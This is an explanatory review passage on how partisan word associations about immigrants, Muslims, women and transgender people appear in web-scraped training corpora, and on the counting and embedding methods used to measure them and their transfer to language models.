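# Demographic word associations in web-scraped training data and how language models reproduce them

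## Web corpora, partisan sources and language models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are computer programs that learn to predict text. A language model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text too large for anyone to read, and most of that text comes from the public web. Plenty of it is political, and news sites on the left and right often name the same people differently. In the United States, one outlet writes "undocumented immigrants" where another writes "illegal immigrants". The words for women, Muslims and transgender people also depend a good deal on who is writing. A model that learns from all of this might repeat the wording, but whether it does, and whose wording it repeats, has to be measured.

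### What a web corpus contains

Scraping a web page means using a program to download it and keep the text. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages run by a California nonprofit of the same name. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for Mozilla, Baack (2024) reported that the archive held more than 9.5 petabytes, with pages going back to 2008. The nonprofit had three employees at the time of the research.

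People sometimes describe this archive as the entire internet, which it isn't. Its main engineer told Baack that it holds a very small part of the web. The crawler favours sites to which many other sites link, and the pages are disproportionately in English. Common Crawl also leaves hate speech in on purpose, because some of its users study hate speech. Developers therefore filter the archive before they train anything on it, and each set of filters yields a different corpus. Four corpora come up again and again in this research, because their builders published them or others could rebuild them:

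- C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered copy of one Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in it, a token being a word or a piece of a word.
- The Pile mixes 22 sources, among them medical papers, court opinions and film subtitles. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, give its size as 825 GiB and take only about 18% of the training mix directly from Common Crawl.
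- RefinedWeb makes the opposite bet and uses web pages alone. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, discarded nearly 90% of Common Crawl's documents, kept five trillion tokens and released 600 billion of them.
- Dolma holds three trillion tokens, about four-fifths of them from Common Crawl and the rest from code, Reddit, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia, by the count of Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*.

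Token totals are rough guides, since they depend on the tool that cuts up the text. Soldaini and colleagues credit C4 with 175 billion.

Dodge and colleagues found that Google's patent search supplies more text to C4 than any other website. The 25 largest sources also include the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, Al Jazeera, Wikipedia and a stock-tips site. C4 therefore contains news, but it also contains a great deal of text with no political content.

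Most developers of leading commercial models disclose little about their corpora, as Soldaini and colleagues complained, and many models that count as "open" come without their training text. A fully open release also includes the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one such release, a family of models published with its corpus, Dolma 3 (a successor to the Dolma above), and copies of the models saved at intermediate stages of training. Research on the link between training text and model behaviour relies heavily on such releases, but their models are usually smaller and weaker than the ones most people use.

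### Learning by prediction

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes two versions of the training task. Older models such as BERT learned to fill in words hidden from a passage, using the text on both sides. The models behind chatbots learn to predict the next word using only the text before it.

A corpus might contain the sentence "The senator met with Muslim leaders." Software first splits it into tokens (a long word like "preposterous" might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous"). Given "The senator met with Muslim", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which usually has between 30,000 and 250,000 entries. Since the actual next word is "leaders", training then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make "leaders" slightly more probable next time. This process is repeated at every position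 in the text, across billions or trillions of tokens.

A line from a court ruling and a line from an angry blog change a model's parameters by the same procedure, which does not involve judging whether either line is true or fair. Builders do vary how many pages of each kind they include and how often they repeat them. Gao and colleagues, for example, went through Wikipedia three times for each pass over the Common Crawl portion of The Pile.

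Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or produce more questions, since the web also contains lists of questions. Baack notes that such models do not reliably follow instructions and are very likely to reproduce biased material from their training text.

Post-training turns a base model into something people can use. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same word prediction on a much smaller set of example answers, many of them written by people. Further stages reward responses preferred by human raters or by a program standing in for them. The stages and their order vary between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares six base models with their finished versions, lists three stages for OLMo 2: fine-tuning, training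 on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, put reinforcement learning before the paired answers and added a final alignment stage. Olmo 3 has two separate lines of post-training that start from the same base model, one for explicit reasoning and one for conversation.

A chatbot's answers don't reliably show whether it learned a bias from web data, because post-training also shapes them. A chatbot that refuses to finish a hostile sentence about Muslims may have learned to refuse in post-training and still be able to produce the hostile continuation. A slanted answer may likewise come from the fine-tuning examples rather than from scraped news.

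### Two ways to call a text partisan

A partisan source is a website or outlet that a rating organization or a text classifier has placed on the political left or right. The label does not measure how accurate the source is.

AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check supply most of the relevant bias labels. AllSides' *Media Bias* page lists over 2,400 rated sources. AllSides scores outlets from −6 (left) to +6 (right), using panels of reviewers from the left, center and right, and surveys in which ordinary readers judge articles with the outlet's name removed. Media Bias/Fact Check has reviewed 10,808 sources, according to its *About This Data* page. Its *Methodology* page describes a scale from −10 to +10 that gives 35% weight each to an outlet's economic and social positions, and 15% each to the balance of its news reporting and the slant of its editorials. Reviewers must read at least 10 headlines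 and five full stories, a small sample for a site that publishes hundreds a week.

These ratings depend partly on how outlets write about immigrants, so using them to compare the two camps' language on that subject is somewhat circular. Immigration is one of the issues in Media Bias/Fact Check's social score. AllSides (2026) moved *The Bulwark*, an American political site, from Lean Right to Left after reviewers read 15 headlines and seven articles, and one of the articles they cited as left-leaning compared current immigration policy with Nazism. The ratings also rest on many other things, so comparing the camps' vocabularies still has value, but some of the difference comes from how the outlets were rated. Ratings also change over time, so a corpus may hold pages that *The Bulwark* published while it was rated Lean Right.

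The alternative is to classify each document individually. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to sort samples from several corpora into left, right and neutral. This method can classify blogs and forum posts that no rating body will review. But on news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning ones and only 59% of the left-leaning ones, often mistaking left-leaning articles for neutral. It did better on web documents from Dolma, finding 89% of the right-leaning ones and 81% of the left-leaning ones. A raw count from this classifier would tend to understate the share of left-leaning documents.

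Outlet labels and document labels often disagree. For *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (2026), Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues trained a language model on expert ratings and scored about a million articles that roughly 100 leading American outlets published in 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet. The *New York Times*, for example, ran columns by Paul Krugman, who is on the left, and by Bret Stephens, whom they offer as the kind of *Times* columnist a Republican might read. Outlets with an obvious leaning also reprint Reuters and Associated Press stories word for word, as *It's All Relative* (2023) points out. Still, Braghieri and colleagues' average scores for each outlet correlated at 0.87 with an established outlet-level measure. An outlet's rating therefore describes its average slant well but is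 a poor guide to any one page. This is a problem for corpus research because Common Crawl doesn't keep complete copies of sites, and the pages it holds may not resemble the average.

An older result seems to conflict with this. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, gathered 34,737 articles from AllSides and found that only 3.11% had a different label from their outlet. The difference is partly due to using only three categories, since an article can differ greatly from its outlet's average and still get the same label. Baly and colleagues describe the labels as manual judgements of individual articles, but Ceron and colleagues class them among labels inferred from the source. If Ceron and colleagues are right, the agreement is close to automatic. The 2026 figures are the better guide to how much articles vary.

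Careful readers can disagree about whether an article is biased because the word has several meanings. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) distinguishes between a tone of praise or blame, selective attention to some issues, and framing that pushes readers toward one interpretation. An outlet that wrote about immigrants only in crime reports would look slanted in its selection even if its tone were neutral, and its articles would often put "immigrants" next to "arrested".

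### Associations, stereotypes, insults and opinions

A demographic term is a word that names a group of people, such as "women" or "Muslims". Another word is associated with it if the two appear near each other more often than chance would predict. For example, "border" and "immigrants" are associated if "border" appears near "immigrants" ten times as often as it would in shuffled text. Researchers measure the strength of an association with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of that ratio, or study it through word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from the contexts in which each word appears.

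A stereotype is a generalisation about what members of a group are like, and it can be flattering, as in "Immigrants are hard-working." An insult expresses contempt, as when a commenter calls immigrants vermin. A policy opinion is a view about what a government should do, such as "The country should admit fewer immigrants."

It is easy to infer one of these from another, but the inference is usually wrong. A report of an arson attack on a mosque puts "attack" near "Muslims", and so does a report of an attack that Muslims carried out. A program that counts neighbouring words will score the two alike. An article that quotes a slur to condemn it adds to the slur's count. People can argue for low immigration in respectful language, or for open borders while holding patronising ideas about immigrants.

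Studies of language models also differ in whether they measure political stances or word associations. Ceron and colleagues tested whether models agree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one in favour of free childcare for at least three days a week. They called what they measured "stance" because "bias" tends to suggest a fault to correct. A model's stance on migration policy doesn't show which adjectives the model associates with migrants.

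### Three links

The claim that partisan wording passes from the web into language models breaks into three parts:

1. Left-leaning and right-leaning sources use different words around the same group.
2. Their pages enter training corpora, in amounts large enough to matter.
3. The model reproduces the pattern. This is transfer, the appearance in a model's behaviour of an association present in its corpus.

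Tracing a word association from partisan sources to a language model requires separate evidence at each step. Word counts in newspapers can show that outlets differ, but not whether their text affected a model. Even a highly partisan publisher contributes nothing if its site blocks crawlers or a filter removes its pages, so finding out which pages were included requires searching the corpus. If the model shows the same association as the corpus, it may have learned it there or acquired it in post-training. Even if the model learned it in pretraining, the association may also appear in novels, court rulings and encyclopedias, in which case deleting every partisan page would change very little. The cleanest way to distinguish these explanations is to train otherwise identical models on different text and compare them.

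Early evidence from Dodge and colleagues falls short of this. They put 294,000 questions about 15 ethnic groups to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. Each question named two people and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver, though the text gave no basis for an answer. Jewish people were among the groups the model favoured most, and Arabs were among those it favoured least. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs containing "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". This gap was 7.5 percentage points across the corpus, 4.5 in its *New York Times* articles and zero in its Al Jazeera articles.

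The wording around a group varies by outlet within a single corpus, and the corpus as a whole leans the same way as the model. But a gap between two groups can only point in two directions, so the corpus and model would match half the time by chance. UnifiedQA was also trained on question-answering datasets after pretraining, and these could have contributed to the model's lean. Nobody changed the corpus to test whether the answers would change. The *New York Times* is an American newspaper and Al Jazeera is a Qatari broadcaster, so the contrast between them is hardly one of left and right.

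## Measuring which words appear with a group's name

Dodge and colleagues compared groups by the share of positive words near their names. That share measures how positive the surrounding text is, but doesn't identify the words in it. To compare how two sets of outlets write about immigrants, a researcher has to count the words that appear near "immigrants" and then decide which counts are unusually high. Different formulas for the second step can rank the same words very differently.

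### Pointwise mutual information

Take two invented corpora, one from right-leaning outlets and one from left-leaning outlets.

| | Right-leaning corpus | Left-leaning corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sentences with "immigrants" | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Sentences with "illegal" | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sentences with both | 200 | 30 |
| Sentences with both, by chance | 10 | 10 |
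| PMI (base 2) | 4.3 | 1.6 |

If the two words had nothing to do with each other, "illegal" would appear in 0.5% of the sentences about immigrants, as it does in each corpus as a whole, and 0.5% of 2,000 is 10. The right-leaning corpus has 20 times as many as that, and the left-leaning corpus has three times as many. PMI is the logarithm of this ratio:

PMI(w, a) = log₂ [ p(w, a) / (p(w) × p(a)) ]

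In this formula, w is any word, a is the demographic term, p(w) and p(a) are the shares of sentences that contain each, and p(w, a) is the share that contains both. Some researchers count within a window of about ten words instead of a sentence. A PMI of zero means that the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and each additional point doubles how often they appear together relative to chance. In both invented corpora, "illegal" appears with "immigrants" more often than expected by chance, but the association is stronger in one than in the other.

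*On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) showed that the difference between a word's PMIs with two contexts is the logarithm of how many times as likely the word is in one context as in the other. In a copy of Wikipedia, "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely near words such as "she" and "woman" as near their male counterparts. In the invented corpora, "illegal" appears in 10% of the right-leaning sentences about immigrants and 1.5% of the left-leaning ones, a ratio of 6.7.

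This shortcut works between two corpora only if the word is equally common in both. Suppose the left-leaning outlets used "illegal" in 1,500 sentences overall. Chance would then predict three shared sentences instead of 10, and the PMI would rise from 1.6 to 3.3, even though the sentences about immigrants were the same. Plain percentages are safer when the base rates differ.

Valentini and colleagues also worked out a margin of error. On the natural-log scale, the standard error is roughly √(1/200 + 1/30), which gives the ratio of 6.7 a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 9.8. With a tenth as much text, the counts would be 20 shared sentences against 3, and the ratio would still be 6.7, but the interval would run from about 2 to 22. Even these intervals are too narrow for news, because the formula treats every sentence as independent, but outlets reprint the same wire stories.

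PMI can give rare words misleadingly high scores. A misspelling that occurred three times in the right-leaning corpus, each time in a sentence about immigrants, would get a PMI of 9.0, more than double the score of "illegal", because only 0.006 such sentences would be expected by chance. The usual remedy is a minimum count. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, listed the words most associated with gender, race and age terms in sentences written by language models, and required at least three co-occurrences, a minimum the misspelling would meet.

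PMI also misses synonyms. A program counting "illegal" ignores "unlawful" and "illegals" unless someone adds them to the list.

### One group against the others

A second measure compares groups within a single corpus. It divides the probability of a word in sentences about one group by the average of that probability over a set of groups:

score(w, a) = p(w | a) / average of p(w | a′) over all groups a′

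Suppose "illegal" appears in 10% of the right-leaning corpus's sentences about immigrants, 1% of those about Muslims, 0.5% of those about women, and 0.5% of those about transgender people. The average is 3%, so immigrants score 3.3. Adding refugees to the set, at 8%, raises the average to 4% and lowers the score for immigrants to 2.5, even though the text hasn't changed. The score also cannot exceed the number of groups in the set, which makes results from four groups hard to compare with results from fifty.

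### Log-odds with a prior

Political scientists ran into the rare-word problem when they tried to list the words that separate Democrats from Republicans. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared methods using US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's word shares from the other's produced lists full of "to" and "the", because the shares of the most common words vary most by chance. Ratios gave too much weight to rare words instead. The odds of a Republican saying "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but for "April" the figure was 7.4. Monroe and colleagues argued that setting a minimum count only removes the silliest entries without fixing the cause.

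Their solution starts by adding a pretend sample of ordinary text to both sides. Statisticians call this a prior, and it pulls every word towards "no difference" until there is enough evidence to pull it back. The log-odds difference for a word is then:

δ = log [ (y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α) ] − log [ (y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α) ]

The y's are the word's counts on each side, the n's are the total numbers of words, α₀ is the size of the pretend sample, and α is the number of times the word occurs in it. Dividing δ by its standard error, roughly √(1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)), gives a z-score. Values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

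At 20 words per sentence, the sentences about immigrants in each invented corpus total 40,000 words. An imaginary sample of 10,000 ordinary words would contain "illegal" 2.5 times. "Illegal" then gets a z-score of 9.7, while the misspelling, which had a much higher PMI, gets 0.2. In the Senate speeches, a prior based on everything senators said removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the top 20 Republican words and added "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary".

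The z-score mixes the size of a difference with the amount of evidence for it. Ten times as much text roughly triples the score, so in a web-sized corpus a trivial difference can get a very high score. Researchers must also use their judgement to set the size of the pretend sample. Monroe and colleagues used 500 words per party per day, which had little effect on the topics senators discussed most but outweighed the real text on topics they rarely raised.

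### Embedding tests

One popular method of training word embeddings in effect compresses a large table of PMI values, a result that *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) builds on. The compression also picks up indirect links. "Immigrants" and "unlawful" may end up close together because both often appear near "border", even if they never appear in the same sentence.

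Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the standard test, the Word Embedding Association Test or WEAT. It takes two sets of target words, such as names typical of two ethnic groups, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. For each target word w it computes:

s(w) = average cosine(w, pleasant words) − average cosine(w, unpleasant words)

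The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. The effect size is the average s for the first target set minus the average s for the second, divided by the standard deviation of s across all target words.

Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings trained on web text to reproduce a range of associations that psychologists had found in people. Some were harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects. Others concerned race and gender, and some matched facts, such as how many women work in each career.

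WEAT became very popular, but it has serious flaws. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when each set contains only one word, the effect size is always at its maximum of 2 in one direction or the other, however small the underlying difference. They showed that "door" is significantly more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they are "man" and "woman". Longer word lists help, but researchers still have to choose which words to include.

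Word frequency can also distort gender bias scores computed from embeddings. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia, which destroys every real association, and trained embeddings on the result. Common words still scored as male, probably because "he" occurs 11.8 million times in that corpus and "she" only 3.5 million. PMI scores from the shuffled text did not depend on frequency in this way, though they skewed slightly male throughout. Frequency could also affect comparisons between embeddings trained on left-leaning news and embeddings trained on right-leaning news, because the two sets of sources may mention a group at quite different rates.

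*ML-EAT* (2024) points out that WEAT also reduces its results to a single effect size and p-value. These could look the same whether both groups are close to "unpleasant", one slightly closer than the other, or one is close to "pleasant" and the other to "unpleasant".

For many purposes, plain counting does about as well as embeddings. When Valentini, Rosati and colleagues compared Wikipedia's gender associations for occupations with the real share of women in each, the correlation was 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for two kinds of embedding. A researcher can trace a PMI score back to the sentences that produced it, which seems more valuable than a 0.02 gain in correlation. Embedding scores are also a poor guide to what a system will do. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) states this finding in its title, and notes that WEAT was first used to show that bias was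 present and only later as a predictor.

### Adding regard to the counts

None of these formulas distinguishes "Immigrants reported the illegal landlord" from "Illegal immigrants are ruining the town". Researchers try to make this distinction by measuring regard, which is whether a sentence presents a group positively, neutrally or negatively. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues at IBM made the most direct use of regard on training text in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025). They sampled over three million English documents from Common Crawl and analysed up to 100,000 sentences for each demographic term.

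The initial list had 97 keywords, including "Muslim", "female" and "trans". They were grouped into 10 classes, including religion, nationality, disability, race or ethnicity, and gender or sexuality. No class covered immigration status or political belief.

Many of these keywords have other meanings, so the next step was word-sense disambiguation, or working out a word's meaning from its context. For example, "Asian" refers to people in "Asian visitors" but not in "Asian cuisine". The team used Mixtral, a large language model, to label 1,000 sentences per keyword, then trained a much smaller model on those labels so that they could process far more text. The two models agreed at a kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate, but some sentences are unclear, and people checking a few of the keywords did about as well, at 0.56 to 0.70.

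The team trained a second small model to label regard, using Mixtral's labels for up to 50,000 sentences per keyword. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.91 overall and 0.82 when all categories counted equally, however rare. Because the team also used Mixtral models to double-check the test set, these scores mostly measure how closely the small model matches Mixtral. If Mixtral labelled sentences about one group as hostile more readily than similar sentences about another, the results would show a difference between the groups that was not in the text. The team acknowledged that Mixtral may be biased, but did not say how much this could affect any one result.

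The final score combines frequency with regard. For a word w, a group a and a regard label r, it is the smaller of two numbers:

score(w, a, r) = min [ p(w | a) / average over groups, p(r | w, a) / average over the three labels ]

The first number is the group comparison described earlier. In the second, the three label probabilities add up to 1, so they always average one third. Because the score is the smaller of the two numbers, a word scores well as a negative association only if it is unusually common near the group and well over a third of those sentences are negative about the group.

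With frequency alone, the top words for "arab" were mostly names, such as "palestinian", "israeli", "syrian" and "lebanon". Adding regard produced a positive list that included "generosity", "hospitality", "poets" and "astronaut", and a negative list that included "terrorist", "assaults", "bomb" and "destruction".

For "white", the frequency list began with "supremacist", "collar" and "privileged". The negative list had "supremacist", "racists" and "mob", while the positive one had "teammates", "educated" and "loving". Over 20% of sentences about white people showed negative regard, the highest share for any racial or ethnic group. This may be partly because writers often don't mention that someone is white unless race is the point of the story, which would make sentences containing "white" an unrepresentative sample of what is written about white people.

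The combined score recovered known stereotypes better than frequency alone. The team compared its results for 53 nationalities with SeeGULL, a published collection of stereotypes. The top 500 words for each nationality included 47% of the negative stereotypes when ranked by the combined score, compared with 25% when ranked by frequency.

Udagawa and colleagues then removed negative sentences from the corpus until no more than 1% of the sentences about any group were negative, and measured how often the worst words still appeared. The probability of "terrorist" in a sentence about Arabs fell to 46% of its former level, and that of "assaults" to 26%. The probability of "supremacist" near "white" fell to 19%, and that of "racists" to 18%. The probabilities of "generosity" and "hospitality" near "arab" rose slightly, to as much as 112% of their former levels.

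The associations were certain to weaken somewhat, because the team chose words from negative sentences and then deleted negative sentences. The 46% is more interesting. Many sentences that put "terrorist" near "Arab" were not negative about Arabs, according to the classifier, and the association survived in them. The deletions also had a drawback, since the method would target sentences such as a report of an assault by three white men who made racist comments, which reads like ordinary crime news.

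The test shows that deleting sentences can weaken an association in a corpus. Because of the expense, the team did not retrain any language model on the rebalanced text, so the test does not show whether a model trained on it would behave differently. The test also did not separate left-leaning from right-leaning pages.

### How counts mislead

Even careful filtering leaves some ambiguity. "Collar" is presumably near the top of the list for "white" because of white-collar jobs, which have nothing to do with race. In a partisan comparison, such errors cancel out only if both sides use the unrelated meaning equally often, and a business paper will write "white-collar" more often than a campaign site does.

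Quotation is harder to deal with. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, as when someone quotes or comments on a phrase. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who writes that Jews are born greedy and another who replies that this charge comes from medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 such pairs of statements and replies, the longest stretch of shared wording averaged 3.4 words, and a counting program picks up this shared wording. Journalists and courts also repeat harmful language for their own reasons.

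A program that reads for meaning should do better, but the task is hard for small models that are cheap enough to run on millions of sentences. Even GPT-4, a leading model at the time, mistook 20% of the mentions of hate speech for uses when Gligorić and colleagues tested it. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) isolates the problem with 163 pairs of sentences in a mix of Hindi and English. Both sentences in a pair contain the same slur about the same subject, and only the framing determines whether each sentence is misogynistic.

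How much this distorts a whole corpus is less certain. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) looked at online replies that pushed back against hate speech. Deleting quoted passages and replacing common slurs with "person" barely changed how toxic the replies appeared, which suggests that mentions were rare there. News articles probably quote more than forum replies. In the invented corpora, a left-leaning column objecting to the phrase "illegal immigrants" would add to the count of 30, and a right-leaning column mocking the word "undocumented" would make it look more typical of the right.

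News events also affect which words appear with a group's name. In the IBM team's data, the words most typical of "ukrainian" included "inquiry", "trump", "phone" and "joe", which seem to come from coverage of Donald Trump's first impeachment. "Chinese" appeared with "epidemic" and "outbreak". "Breathe" was on the negative lists for both "black" and "white", almost certainly because of news reports about Black men who said "I can't breathe" as police restrained them. These words reflect what was in the news when people wrote the pages, so a crawl from another year would produce different ones.

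Events can shift a word's association from one party to the other. Monroe and colleagues tracked the word "Iraq" in Senate speeches on defence. It was associated with neither party before the attacks of September 2001, became associated with Republicans afterwards, and drifted towards the Democrats as the war's costs grew. Two partisan corpora from different years could differ in their use of "Iraq" only because of their dates.

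A difference in topic is easily mistaken for a difference in attitude. Suppose that in both invented corpora, "illegal" appears in one of every eight sentences about immigrants in stories on border enforcement, and in none of those in other stories. If enforcement stories supply 1,600 of the right-leaning corpus's 2,000 sentences about immigrants and 240 of the left-leaning corpus's, the counts are exactly 200 and 30. The PMI scores are still 4.3 and 1.6, even though border reporters on both sides use the word equally often.

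Monroe and colleagues sorted speeches by topic before comparing the parties, and anyone comparing outlets can do the same with articles. Comparing within topics shows how outlets word the same story, but it leaves out the editorial choice of which stories to run. An outlet that keeps returning to border enforcement exposes its readers, and any model trained on its pages, to "illegal" beside "immigrants" more often. Comparing all of the outlets' text captures both wording and story choice.

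## How left- and right-leaning outlets write about the four groups

In American news, right-leaning outlets write "illegal immigrants" and left-leaning outlets write "undocumented immigrants". The idea that one side uses hostile words for a group and the other uses kind ones is fairly accurate for immigrants, the group that researchers have studied most. It is less accurate for Muslims and women, and there is little evidence to test it for transgender people.

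### Immigrants

The phrases "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" refer to the same people but convey different attitudes. In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) call what a phrase refers to its denotation and the attitude it conveys its connotation. They found that popular language models mix the two in a single list of numbers, so they trained a network to separate them. This moved "immigrants" and "aliens" closer together in denotation and further apart in connotation.

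Pairs like this are useful for comparing outlets because both phrases refer to the same subject. An outlet that covers the border every day will print both more often than one that rarely covers it, but how often it uses one rather than the other is a choice of wording.

In *Machine-Learning media bias*, D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2021) searched for outlets' phrase preferences without choosing the phrases in advance. They scraped about three million articles that 100 outlets published in 2019 and 2020, and analysed 779,174 of them by topic, including 23,418 on US immigration. For each topic, a program ranked phrases by how much they revealed about which outlet published an article. The ranking weighted the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a phrase and an outlet by how often they occurred together, so a rare misspelling couldn't reach the top. The program also dropped any phrase that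 came almost entirely from one outlet, and the researchers then screened the top 1,000 remaining phrases by hand.

They modelled the remaining counts with a formula that, in its usual form, is:

expected count of phrase i in outlet j = exp( Σₖ wₖ Uᵢₖ Vⱼₖ )

Each phrase has a few coordinates (the U's), each outlet has matching ones (the V's), and the w's set how much each coordinate matters. The first coordinate mostly reflects how common each phrase is and how much each outlet publishes. When a phrase and an outlet are at the same end of the second coordinate, the outlet uses that phrase more often than these two factors alone would predict.

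The program was not given the outlets' political leanings, but its ordering of them on immigration roughly matched their AllSides ratings. The phrases that separated the outlets included "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal immigrants." This method partly avoids the circularity of sorting outlets by rating and then comparing their language.

The size of the difference is less clear. For protest coverage, D'Alonzo and Tegmark report how often each outlet used a phrase per article. For immigration, they show only positions on a plot, which indicate which side uses "illegal" more often but not how many times more often. The underlying counts are online.

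They also deleted everything inside quotation marks, to measure journalists' own words and not those of the politicians they quote. This is sensible, but it probably removes some evidence too, because some right-leaning writers put the word "refugees" in quotation marks to sneer at the idea that the people are refugees. A language model trained on complete articles learns from the quotations as well.

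*Partisan US News Media Representations of Syrian Refugees* (Chen, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2022) treats left-leaning and right-leaning English as two languages, a method that can find differences between words that nobody would think to compare. The researchers collected 47,388 articles that 228 American sources published between 2011 and 2021, and placed each source on the political spectrum by its share of retweets associated with Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. They trained separate word embeddings on the left-leaning and right-leaning articles, aligned the two sets using a list of known word pairs, and "translated" each left-leaning word into its nearest right-leaning neighbour.

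Most words should translate into themselves, as "food" into "food", but some changed between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Left-leaning "newcomers" became right-leaning "refugees", "babies" became "men", "youth" became "radicals", and "aliens" became "terrorists". These pairings mean that the two words appear in similar surroundings, not that right-leaning outlets write "men" wherever left-leaning outlets write "babies".

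These pairs are the most extreme ones available. Two reviewers ranked the 5,000 most frequent pairs by how much the meanings differed and kept the 18 that appeared in both of their top 30s. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 5,000 translated normally. They also didn't run the method on two halves of the left-leaning articles, which would have shown how many odd pairs appear by chance. Chance pairs seem likely because right and center-right sources supplied under 14% of the articles, and embeddings trained on so little text are noisy.

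Some of their interpretations are also weakly supported. They took the match between left-leaning "demonstrators" and right-leaning "protesters" as a sign that the right sees the same people as violent, but D'Alonzo and Tegmark found that the left favored "protests" and the right favored "riots".

The pair "babies" and "men" is more convincing because the example sentences fit it. A left-leaning article described women, children and babies among those who drowned on the way from Turkey, while a right-leaning one said that most of the "refugees" were young men leaving safe countries for a better life in Europe. Chen and colleagues point out that 47% of the Syrian refugees in the United States were under 14 and 47% were female. By those figures, both vocabularies leave out about half of the refugees. But the right-leaning sentence was about arrivals in Europe, so the American figures can't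 show whether it was wrong.

In a second test, a BERT model extracted answers to four questions from the articles, and experts picked the five most representative answers per question from a sample of 1,000. For "What do you think of refugees?", the left-leaning answers included "innocent", "civilians" and "new citizens", and the right-leaning ones included "unclean" and "Homegrown terrorists". Answers from centrist sources ranged from "supportive" to "jihadis". Because these are hand-picked examples, they can't show how common each view was.

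Results for headlines are more mixed. *Moral Framing and Ideological Bias of News* (Mokhberian, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020) scored 3,242 headlines about immigration, mostly from 2016 and the first half of 2017, against lists of moral words. For each moral theme, it measured whether a headline's words were closer to the theme's virtues or its vices. Right-leaning headlines were closer to words about harm, such as "attack", "kill" and "endanger", and to general words of condemnation. Left-leaning headlines were closer to general words of approval, but also to words about impurity, such as "filth", "disease" and "disgust".

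The last result doesn't fit the simple story. Left-leaning outlets may have been reporting degrading remarks about immigrants, or dirty conditions in detention, but the scores don't show whether they were. A worse problem for this topic is that the word lists include "immigrant", "foreign" and "terrorist" among the vices opposed to group loyalty, and "illegal" among those opposed to authority, so a headline can score as immoral just for naming its subject. This should affect the results for harm and impurity less. Overall, the moral scores predicted a headline's side correctly about 70% of the time, compared with about half for guessing, so the two sides' headlines overlap a lot.

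Another comparison mostly found no difference. In *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) used 101,000 articles from HuffPost, on the left, and 81,000 from Breitbart, on the right, all published between 2010 and 2020. The articles came from Common Crawl, so they are the kind of text that goes into training corpora. The researchers trained an embedding on each outlet, aligned the two, and measured how similar each word's vector was in both. The median similarity was 0.60 for hand-picked politically loaded words and 0.56 for the whole shared vocabulary. The loaded words were, if anything, slightly more alike, although the researchers had expected them to differ the most.

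Only a few words, including "immigrants", "immigration" and "border", appeared in noticeably different contexts in left- and right-leaning outlets. Partisan differences in language may be concentrated in a small number of words.

### Muslims

Several of the mismatched pairs from the refugee study concern Islam. "Extremists" in left-leaning outlets matched "islamists" in right-leaning ones, and both "extremism" and "islam" matched "jihad". Chen and colleagues concluded that both sides linked Syrian refugees with extremism, but right-leaning outlets more often tied the extremism to religion.

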